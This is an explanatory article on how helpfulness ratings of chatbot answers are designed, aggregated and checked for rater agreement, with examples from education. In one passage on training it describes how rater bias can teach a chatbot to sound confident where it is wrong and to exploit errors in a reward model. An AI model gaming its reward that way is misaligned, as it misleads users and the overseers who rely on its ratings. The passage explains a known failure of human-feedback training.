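# Helpfulness ratings of chatbot answers: what they measure, how reliable they are, and what they miss in education

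## What is a helpfulness rating, and what is it used for?

A helpfulness rating is a score a person gives to a chatbot's answer, or to a whole conversation, for how helpful it was. The person usually chooses one of five or seven ordered options. Researchers and companies use these ratings because no instrument measures helpfulness directly, and asking people costs little and works for almost any kind of request.

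The wording of the question varies a good deal between studies. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. After an hour with an AI tutor, the students were asked: "How helpful was your tutor conversation for your learning?" They answered on a scale from 1 ("Not at all helpful") to 5 ("Extremely helpful"). In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where an AI tutor comments on code that fails an automatic test. Students could rate each comment on five levels, from "helpful, all fixed" at the top to "misleading or wrong feedback" at the bottom. The levels in between were for comments that helped without fixing everything, comments that made sense but didn't help, and comments that neither helped nor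 made sense.

Both questions use a five-point helpfulness scale, but they measure different things. The GRE students rated how an hour of conversation had affected their learning, and they did so before the final test, so each rating was partly a guess. The Berkeley students rated a single comment, largely by what happened to their code. If a comment simply contained the corrected line, a student could honestly rate it 5 on the Berkeley scale but might rate it 2 for its effect on their learning. The Berkeley scale also mixes three criteria. The top two options depend on whether the program now works, the next two on whether the comment made sense, and the lowest on whether it was true. A student who perfectly understood a false comment therefore has to decide which criterion matters most.

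Another version comes from *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. Its scale has seven options, from "above and beyond" down to "not helpful at all". The instructions define a helpful answer as one that meets the explicit and implicit expectations in the user's request. They then list twelve considerations, including task completion, conciseness and chat formatting, but not whether the user learns anything.

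Helpfulness is what psychologists call a "construct", an idea that can be measured only after someone decides what counts as a sign of it. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies, published up to 2021, of chatbots built for practical tasks. They found that researchers measured the same construct in many different ways and sometimes gave different constructs the same name. Average ratings of 4.1 from two studies may therefore measure very different things.

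### Who gives the rating

A user rating comes from the person who asked the question. That person knows why they asked it, what they had already tried, and whether the answer made sense to them, but they often don't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. A student who could reliably spot a false step in a derivation would have had less need to ask for help. Students also cannot know, when they rate an answer, what they will remember a week later.

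Third-party raters are people paid by a company or research team to judge answers to other people's questions. They can judge thousands of answers under common instructions and look up facts if they have time, but they have to guess the asker's purpose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their raters had not written the requests and might misread the intention behind them. The raters marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests.

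Errors in such guesses are easier to measure for emotions than for helpfulness. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters can probably infer the purpose of a clearly worded question more easily than a writer's emotions from a post, so these figures are a reason for caution about third-party helpfulness ratings, not an estimate of their error.

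Researchers in education sometimes ask third-party raters to imagine being the student. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), raters read conversations between a student and a maths tutor and gave a pairwise preference, choosing the better of two possible next replies without scoring either. The instructions told them to put themselves "in the student's shoes" and consider which reply they would find more helpful and easier to understand. The form also showed them the correct solution, so they judged how easy a hint was to follow with the answer in front of them, unlike a student who has just made a mistake.

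An expert rating comes from someone trained in the subject or in teaching it. Experts can catch a wrong answer that reads well, and an experienced teacher may recognise the misconception behind a mistake. But most experts are judging questions they did not ask, so, like other third-party raters, they don't know what the student already knew. People also ask chatbots about more subjects than any one expert knows well. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked revised chatbot answers. They marked some examples as "unfamiliar" and said they could not guarantee that the revisions had made nothing worse.

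The people who rate a chatbot's replies in a study may not be the people it was replying to. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on chatbots that offer emotional support, reports helpfulness ratings from members of the public on a 0-to-4 scale, along with assessments of some of the same replies by clinically trained raters and LLM judges. Despite the word "users" in the title, the members of the public were third-party raters reading posts that somebody else had written.

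### Items, scales and outcomes

Most rating questions use a method that the American psychologist Rensis Likert set out in *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (Likert, 1932). He put a series of statements to people, scored each reply on an ordered set of options, and combined the scores. A Likert item is one question of this form, such as the GRE students' question about their conversation. A Likert scale, strictly, is several items on one subject combined into a single score.

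Using a single item instead of a combined score can change a result. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students in a programming course answered several items about how the tutor taught, and the combined "Didactics" score averaged 3.81. Two of the items, on the tutor's memory of the conversation and its consistency with the course, averaged 4.13 and 4.21, so a researcher who had asked only one of those two would have reported a higher score. Many researchers, including Ouyang's team and Niousha's, nevertheless use "Likert scale" for a single item. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restricts the term in a different way, to ratings of how far a person agrees with a statement.

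Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when raters or occasions change. A student who rates an answer 4 today and the same answer 2 tomorrow is an unreliable rater of it, and Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which people changed their ratings within minutes. Validity is how far the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so one score can support some conclusions better than others. A 5 from a student who enjoyed a tutoring session may be good evidence of enjoyment but poor evidence of progress in algebra. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since ten raters who all mistake a faulty proof for a sound one agree perfectly.

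Ratings record what people think of an answer. A task outcome is a measured result of using the chatbot, such as how many minutes an office worker needs to finish an email the chatbot drafted. In education, even a good task outcome can mislead, because the chatbot may have done the student's work. Researchers therefore use unaided tests, which students take without the chatbot. Learning gain is the score on an unaided test after study minus the score before it. Northcutt and colleagues express it in percentage points, so a student who answers 12 of 27 questions correctly before tutoring and 15 of 27 afterwards has moved from 44.4% to 55.6%, a gain of about 11 points. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the test, so researchers compare it with the gain of students who received no tutoring.

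### From attitude surveys to AI assistants

Helpfulness became an explicit aim for AI assistants in the early 2020s. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". It described helpfulness in two ways. In the main text, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task or question, as concisely and efficiently as it can, asks for details it lacks, and suggests another approach when a request is ill-informed. In an appendix, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests.

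For most requests, the same answer is best under both accounts. They differ when a student asks for the solution to a homework problem, because supplying it is a clear attempt at the task but may not be in the student's interest. Askell and colleagues described their criteria as at least somewhat subjective. In practice, they showed people two responses and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one, so each person had to decide what "helpful" meant. The group later trained an assistant on human feedback in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and counted the 2021 paper as "step zero".

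OpenAI's InstructGPT work, from the same period, used both scores and comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who scored each answer's overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered more specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the answers to the same request. Their guidelines defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, for example by using clear language and not rambling. The seven-point score covered more than helpfulness, because the guidelines for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks.

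### Comparing, monitoring and training

One use of ratings is to compare systems. Ouyang and colleagues used average scores on the seven-point scale to compare InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, that they had tuned on public collections of language tasks. Their main comparison was pairwise, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Northcutt and colleagues also averaged students' ratings for each of 12 AI tutors.

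Companies and universities also use ratings to monitor a chatbot that people are already using. The Berkeley ratings are an example, and they show a persistent problem with missing ratings. Rating was optional, and students rated only about 38% of the comments that the researchers sampled, so nobody knows how they would have rated the rest. Records of use can provide some of the missing information, but heavy use doesn't necessarily mean that students find a chatbot helpful. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), students on a cybersecurity course sent an AI tutor 142,526 queries, but only about half of the students surveyed judged the tutor useful, and 57.3% stopped using it or used it less as the semester went on.

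The remaining use is training, and here human judgements change the chatbot itself. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the rankings and not on the seven-point scores. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that assigns any answer a number, its reward. If two answers have rewards *a* and *b*, the model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the first is

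1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The researchers then adjusted the chatbot over many requests to produce answers with higher rewards.

Errors in raters' judgement do more damage when ratings are used to train a chatbot than when they are used to compare chatbots. Suppose that raters unknowingly add half a point for a confident tone. In a comparison, the error cancels out if the chatbots are equally confident and may produce a wrong ranking if they are not, but it doesn't change their answers. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and a confident tone is easier to produce than a correct answer, so the chatbot may come to sound confident everywhere, including where it is wrong. If raters with the same bias then assess the new version, they will record the change as an improvement.

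Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty to keep the chatbot from being optimized too heavily for the reward. The penalty grew as the chatbot's answers drifted from those it gave before this stage of training. It limits how much the answers change, but doesn't separate real improvements from exploited errors in the reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers raised a related worry that their techniques might align models only "on the surface".

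People who use ratings in any of these ways usually infer that the assistant rated more helpful is the better one. This inference can fail in three ways. Other raters, or the same raters a week later, might have reversed the result. Something besides the quality of the answers might have raised the score. And even if the raters judged soundly what they could see, they might not have been able to see the benefit that matters, such as a student's performance in an exam.

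There is evidence both for and against this inference. Raters preferred InstructGPT models to GPT-3, and on tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, the InstructGPT models also made up information less often (21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3). But Elangovan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu for sorting categories to a one-level menu, although the one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors.

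## How does the design of the scale change the result?

Anyone who collects helpfulness ratings has to decide how many options to offer, how to word them, whether to ask about a single answer or a whole conversation, and whether to average the scores. Some of these decisions have small or uncertain effects, but others, including averaging, can change which of two chatbots ranks higher.

### Points, labels and midpoints

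Likert suggested five options, and later researchers have not agreed on a better number. *Four Years in Review* (2020), a review of rating scales in studies of people and robots, cites one study that found no further benefit above six options and another that put the best number between four and six. It also cites a simulation in which eleven worked best, because finer scores come closer to a measurement with equal steps. But a simulation can't measure how much effort it takes to choose, and another study found that response quality fell above eleven options. For a helpfulness rating, five and seven options probably work about equally well.

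Scores from different scales are not interchangeable. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning on 16 versions of a scale, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average, or 0.4 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. The size of the effect may differ when people, rather than models, rate helpfulness.

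The numbers on a scale can affect how people answer. In an older experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the two ends were the same. They took a negative number to mean that something bad was present, but a low positive number to mean only that something good was missing. A rater who would give a dull answer 3 out of 10 might therefore hesitate to give it the equivalent −2.

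Some researchers label every option on a rating scale, while others label only the ends. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), people rated conversations on a continuous scale marked "strongly disagree" at one end and "strongly agree" at the other. This allows fine distinctions but leaves each rater to decide what the middle means. Labeling every option leaves less to interpretation, but the labels can also influence the ratings. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that anchors, which are reference points given in numbers or words, significantly changed how people rated a chatbot's replies.

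The evidence on continuous scales is mixed. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) compared four designs and found that continuous scales made raters more consistent with one another. In *Baby Bear* (2024), a single slider was the most efficient way to collect judgements of sentiment, but a single question with ordered options was about as consistent. Jo and colleagues read the wider survey literature as showing that neither format is reliably better.

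Midpoint ratings are also hard to interpret, because a 3 out of 5 can mean that the answer was average, that its good and bad parts cancelled out, or that the rater couldn't tell. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which people repeated their own very high and very low ratings more consistently than those in between. Removing the midpoint makes raters choose a side even when they are undecided. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not let raters call two answers equally good, in order to discourage neutral ratings. The average preference still rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs, because raters disagreed about which answer was better.

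### One score or several

Braggaar and colleagues point out that several measures together can cover more of a construct than any single measure, though they may still miss part of it. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* used seven statements to rate conversations, including that the chatbot was fun, that it stayed on topic and that it kept repeating itself. Agreement with the last statement counts against the chatbot, so researchers must reverse that item's score before combining it with the others. A combined score also hides differences, because a fun chatbot that wanders off topic can get the same score as a dull one that stays on topic.

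Another approach is collecting an overall helpfulness rating along with separate ratings of particular qualities. The best-documented public example is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. To build the first, Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer*, 2023) collected 10,459 requests and had one language model write four answers to each. About 200 raters in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, scored the answers, one rater per answer. They first passed an English assessment and took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

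Raters scored five attributes from 0 to 4: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe an answer and don't grade it, so a 4 for verbosity means a long answer, not a good one. The instructions define every level of every attribute. For helpfulness, the levels are:

- 4: extremely helpful, and fully in the spirit of the request
- 3: mostly helpful, with some room for improvement
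- 2: partly helpful, but missing the overall goal in some way
- 1: borderline unhelpful, though usable in a small way
- 0: not useful at all

One worked example in the instructions is a request to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. An answer that just copied the passage's first sentence received 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A single overall score would have shown that the answer failed, but not that the copied sentence was perfectly clear.

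In practice, however, correctness alone predicted helpfulness almost as well as all four of the other scores combined. Wang and colleagues report that the four together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.8525, so correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (0.8525 squared). This is partly because a "correct" answer in HelpSteer must also cover everything the request asked for. Raters may also have formed one general impression and used it for both scores. The correlation rose to 0.94 in the second dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rise to better models, because factual accuracy matters more when nearly every answer is coherent.

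Separate scores are still useful when they differ. One example in the HelpSteer2 instructions is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, but both get 4 for correctness.

Researchers also have to choose between rating each answer and rating the whole conversation. HelpSteer2's raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, but they read the conversation that led up to it. They could also assume the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question could count as the best reply. Suppose a tutor gives a confusing hint, notices the student's confusion and then explains the idea well. Ratings of each answer would show where the tutor went wrong. A single rating of the conversation might be high because it ended well, or middling because the hint wasted time. Only someone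 who considers the whole conversation can judge whether the tutor repeated or contradicted itself.

### Ordered, but not evenly spaced

A rater who gives one answer a 4 and another a 3 has ranked them but hasn't measured how much better the first one is. Averaging the ratings treats every one-point drop as equal, but in HelpSteer's wording, a drop from 4 to 3 means that the answer has some room for improvement, while a drop from 3 to 2 means that it misses the overall goal.

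Suppose that ten people rate each of two systems from 1 to 5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | five 5s, five 3s | nine 4s, one 3 |
| Mean with equal steps | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Mean if a "4" is worth 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.44 |
| Share rating 4 or 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Share rating 5 | 50% | 0% |

System A scores higher if the steps on the scale are equal, but System B scores higher once a "4" is worth more than about 4.11. If people use "4" for answers nearly as good as a 5, so that it is really worth 4.6, System B leads clearly. The shares in the last two rows require no assumption about spacing, but they favor different systems because half of System A's raters are delighted and the other half are lukewarm. A researcher who publishes only one of these numbers has decided which kind of chatbot is better, so it is safer to publish the full distribution.

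In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) used utility theory, the branch of economics that describes preferences with numbers, to examine the usual practice of ranking systems by their average ratings. They proved that Likert ratings can show the reverse of people's true preferences in certain cases. They also proposed an alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, in which people judge systems as a whole in terms of probabilities. In a test on stories written by GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered the order of the models by size. Average ratings recovered less than half of the expected preferences and showed no significant difference between two of the models, Curie and Davinci. The test assumed that larger models write better stories, and the models are now several generations old, but the proof doesn't depend on the test.

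Ordinal regression is a standard way to analyse ratings without assuming equal steps. It assumes that each rater forms an impression somewhere on a continuous line of quality, and that cut-points divide the line into the available options. An impression between the third and fourth cut-points becomes a 4, for example. The analysis estimates both the cut-points and the position of each system from the ratings, so the options can take up unequal stretches of the line. In a common version, if a system's position is *q*, the probability that a rating falls above a cut-point *c* is

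1 / (1 + e^(c − q)).

If the cut-point between 3 and 4 is at 0 and the one between 4 and 5 is at 2, a system at position 1 would receive a 5 about 27% of the time, a 4 about 46% of the time, and a 3 or lower about 27% of the time. For a system at position 2, those figures would be about 50%, 38% and 12%. The researcher compares the two positions without assigning a value to a "4".

The basic model assumes that the better system is ahead at every cut-point. Systems A and B violate this assumption because A earns more 5s but B earns more ratings of 4 or above. Researchers can extend the model to let raters' impressions vary more widely for one system than for another, but they still have to decide whether an average user or a disappointed one matters more.

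### Choosing between two answers

A pairwise preference avoids the problem of spacing because raters only have to say which answer is better. It also suits vague criteria. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings both by scoring them singly and by comparing them in pairs. They agreed with each other more when comparing pairs, on every quality tested. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most when the criteria are vaguest. Helpfulness is more like overall quality than use of colour, although a painting is very different from a chatbot's answer.

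The main drawback of asking raters to choose between two answers is that their choice doesn't show how good either answer was. A rater can prefer the less confusing of two useless explanations, and the result looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones. Comparison can also exaggerate small differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of LLM judges, found that comparing answers made unimportant differences in tone or style count for more, and that the judges sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ten answers to one request need ten ratings, but they form 45 possible pairs.

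The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each system a strength, and the probability that one system beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, by the same formula that Ouyang's team used for their reward model. Suppose raters prefer system X to system Y in 75 of 100 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and Y to system Z in 60 of 100 (odds of 1.5 to 1). If Z has strength 0, then Y has strength 0.41 and X has 1.50. The model multiplies the odds to predict that X will beat Z by 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, even if raters have never compared the two. When real choices aren't this consistent, a computer searches for the strengths that make all the observed choices most probable.

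Only the differences between strengths have meaning, since adding 10 to every strength wouldn't change any prediction. Reward models trained on preferences have the same limit. Wang and colleagues note in HelpSteer2 that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request doesn't change which answer wins, and that this amount can differ between requests. A reward of 3 for an essay and 1 for a proof therefore doesn't show that the essay was better.

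A thumbs up or down takes one click and records whether the user found an answer good enough. It doesn't record how good the answer was, why the user judged it that way or how it compares with other answers, and each user's standard for "good enough" is unknown. In the example above, System B wins by 90% to 50% if users give a thumbs up to anything they would rate 4 or 5, but System A wins by 50% to 0% if they give it only to a 5. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLBFF* that a good-or-bad mark reflects an unknown mixture of criteria. They keep the two options but attach each judgement to a named principle, such as whether code is readable. They also argue that using two options reduces disagreement, because people differ on what a 3 or a 4 means.

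Votes on public forums have a similar weakness. Reddit scores, for example, also reward humour and visibility. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores became worse than the untrained versions, while models trained on guided comparisons from HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the data budget grew. However, the Reddit texts were forum comments, not chatbot answers, so the voting system may not be the only cause of the difference.

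### When ratings and preferences disagree

Rating answers one at a time can give a different result from comparing them directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The ratings matched the direct choice in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons.

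In 45% of the comparisons, one format (ratings or direct choices) produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2%, although that is about a third of the cases in which both picked a winner. People also disagree within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority of three others, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting cases in which only one side called a tie as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings agreed with the direct choices 63.1% of the time. Much of the mismatch between the formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format.

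The second part of the study provides stronger evidence that the format matters. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both from a language model. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from the chatbot, and human raters then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When the humans made pairwise choices, the reward model trained on choices raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the humans gave ratings instead, the advantage of training on choices disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

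A newer test found much closer agreement between scores and preferences. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the same raters scored two answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and then stated a preference between them. The difference in scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. Closer agreement would be expected because raters saw both answers together and made both judgements in one sitting, and because the researchers removed outlying preferences. Even then, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so a five-point scale is too coarse to record some differences that people can see.

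Wang and colleagues also used these data to train reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must identify the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Training on preferences gave 91.5% using only the direction of each preference, and 92.7% when stronger preferences counted for more. Training first on ratings and then on preferences gave the best results, up to 94.1%. With carefully collected data, the two formats seem to complement each other, and the choice between them matters less than Bansal and colleagues' results suggest.

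### How HelpSteer changed

NVIDIA's researchers changed their later datasets to fix what they saw as flaws in the first design. For HelpSteer2, they collected two answers to each request instead of four, and raters scored them one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would produce a large difference in scores. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The number of raters grew to about 1,000. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings, partly to remove disagreement, and kept 21,362 rated answers.

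Some doubtful scores remained in the dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an answer that listed sources for a student's final project on road reporting. The researchers could not verify the sources, yet the answer had the top helpfulness score of 4, while a similar answer had a 1. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the dataset without rater identifiers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a lenient rater gave the 4 or a normally careful one made a mistake.

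In 2025 the series moved towards written comments and comparisons. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to write two to ten sentences on each answer, beginning with a statement that it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. This opening statement kept the five-point scale, and the rest of the comment gave the reasons that a number leaves out. For the companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preferences on 40,476 pairs of answers, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

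Raters hired by two companies still used the scale differently in the new format. Preferences from Scale AI's raters clustered around −2 and +2, the scores for "better", while those from Translated's raters clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's raters, who handled languages other than English, had easier requests, with answers that differed less. The cause matters if a developer gives stronger preferences more weight in training, because a pair marked "better" then counts twice as much as one marked "slightly better", even if the only difference was which company hired the rater.

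## Do raters agree with one another?

Raters agree about chatbot answers more often than they would by chance, but one person's rating is often a poor guide to another's. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a commonly used result from research published in 2023, in which two people who compared the same pair of answers gave the same verdict (first, second or tie) about 63% of the time. This is close to the 62.7% that Bansal and colleagues found, although they scored ties differently. When neither person in the 2023 research called a tie, the two picked the same winner about 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

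### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand and works well when raters use all the options about equally. It can mislead when they use one option nearly all the time, because two careless raters who call everything "helpful" agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

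kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that two raters judge 100 answers.

| | Rater B: helpful | Rater B: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: helpful | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: not helpful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers and agree on 90. Each says "helpful" 90% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would both say "helpful" on 81% of answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "not helpful" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 helpful and 45 unhelpful answers, and still split the other 10 evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

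When most ratings are at the top of the scale, raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. The low kappa is still a reason for concern, because when Rater A called an answer unhelpful, Rater B agreed only half the time, and unhelpful answers are the ones a developer most needs to find. But only 15 answers received a "not helpful" from at least one rater, so that estimate is imprecise. Publishing the whole table lets readers see both problems.

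Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. In their basic forms, both treat scores of 4 and 5 as just as serious a disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. This is a drawback for helpfulness ratings, because many disagreements are small. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters used a four-point scale to judge how badly chatbots flattered or gave in to users. They gave the same score only 53–55% of the time but came within one point of each other in 92–95% of cases. Raters choosing at random from four options would come within one point 62.5% of the time, which is the baseline for the second figure.

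Krippendorff's alpha can count near misses as partial agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. The ordinal version, which suits most helpfulness ratings, counts a larger gap as a larger disagreement. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it fits studies where each person rates only some answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy from 0 to 2. All three agreed on the correctness of only 55.8% of answers, but alpha was 0.687 because many of the splits were between 1 and 2. Fleiss' kappa was lower for the same ratings.

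Researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, when they treat ratings as numbers with equal steps. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions, one for consistency and one for absolute agreement. Suppose one rater gives three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. The ICC for consistency is 1, because both raters see the same differences between the answers. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67, because the second rater always scores one point lower.

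Consistency is enough when the same people rate every chatbot, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores alike. When different people rate different chatbots, researchers need absolute agreement. Badawi and colleagues needed both because they were comparing LLM judges with clinicians, and the LLM judges systematically gave higher scores. Such a judge can rank chatbots correctly while overrating all of them.

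Neither version of the ICC suits a choice between two answers, because such a choice has no midpoint and no measurable distance between the options. *PsyAgent* (2026) used the ICC for ratings from 1 to 7 and alpha for a choice between two dialogues. Three raters reached an alpha of 0.52 on that choice.

Researchers label these numbers differently. Badawi and colleagues call an ICC below 0.50 poor and one between 0.75 and 0.90 good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, use a more generous guide, under which 0.45 is fair and 0.75 is excellent.

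### What averaging hides

Researchers often publish the reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher than the reliability of any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), six experienced tutors scored each reply to a child's maths mistake from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for how caring it was and for how human it sounded. The reliability for usefulness was 0.82 in both sets of 20 conversations. This figure, reported as ICC(2,6), is the reliability of an average of six tutors' scores. It implies a reliability of about 0.43 for one tutor's scores.

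An *r* of 0.43 means that 43% of the variation in one tutor's scores reflects differences between replies that the tutors agree on. The other 57% comes from that tutor's own habits and mistakes. If the tutors' errors are independent, averaging six tutors' scores leaves the shared part at 43 but cuts the individual part to a sixth of 57, or 9.5. The shared part is then 43 out of 52.5, or 82%. The same calculation gives 69% for three tutors and 90% for 12.

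When six tutors rated how human a reply sounded, their average ratings had reliabilities of only 0.64 and 0.58, which implies about 0.23 and 0.19 for a single tutor. Two tutors could therefore disagree widely about a particular reply even though the study reported "moderate" reliability.

The average of a group's ratings can be almost perfectly reliable even when individual readers clearly differ. In *CWF* (2026), readers judged popular science articles written with the help of AI. Alpha, which describes how far individual readers agreed, ranged from 0.741 to 0.824, while the ICC for the average of each group ranged from 0.966 to 0.979. Which figure is relevant depends on how the ratings are used. The reliability of the average matters for comparing two chatbots that the whole panel has rated, but a teacher reading a single student's rating needs to know how reliable one rater is, as does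 a company training a chatbot on data with one rater per answer, as in the first HelpSteer dataset.

### Separating strict raters from weak answers

Raters sometimes disagree simply because one is stricter than another. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which evaluated a system for interpreting neural networks, beginners gave higher scores than experts on all seven measures. If a study assigned most of one chatbot's answers to beginners and most of another's to experts, the first chatbot would look better even if the two were equally good.

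The many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in 1989, estimates rater severity and removes it from the scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use it for ratings from 1 to 5. For any two neighbouring options, such as 3 and 4, the model is

log-odds of the higher option = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − category threshold.

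The odds are the probability of the higher option divided by the probability of the lower one. Criterion difficulty reflects how much harder it is to earn high scores on some qualities than on others. The category threshold is the extra difficulty of moving from one option to the next. Each step has its own threshold, so the model doesn't assume equal steps, just like the ordinal regression described earlier.

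If an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0, then a rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between a 3 and a 4 has log-odds of 1 of giving the 4, a probability of about 73%. For a stricter rater, with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. In practice, a computer starts with all the observed ratings and finds the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that fit them best. This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one person rates only chatbot X and another rates only chatbot Y, the ratings can't be used to determine whether low scores come from a strict rater or a weak chatbot.

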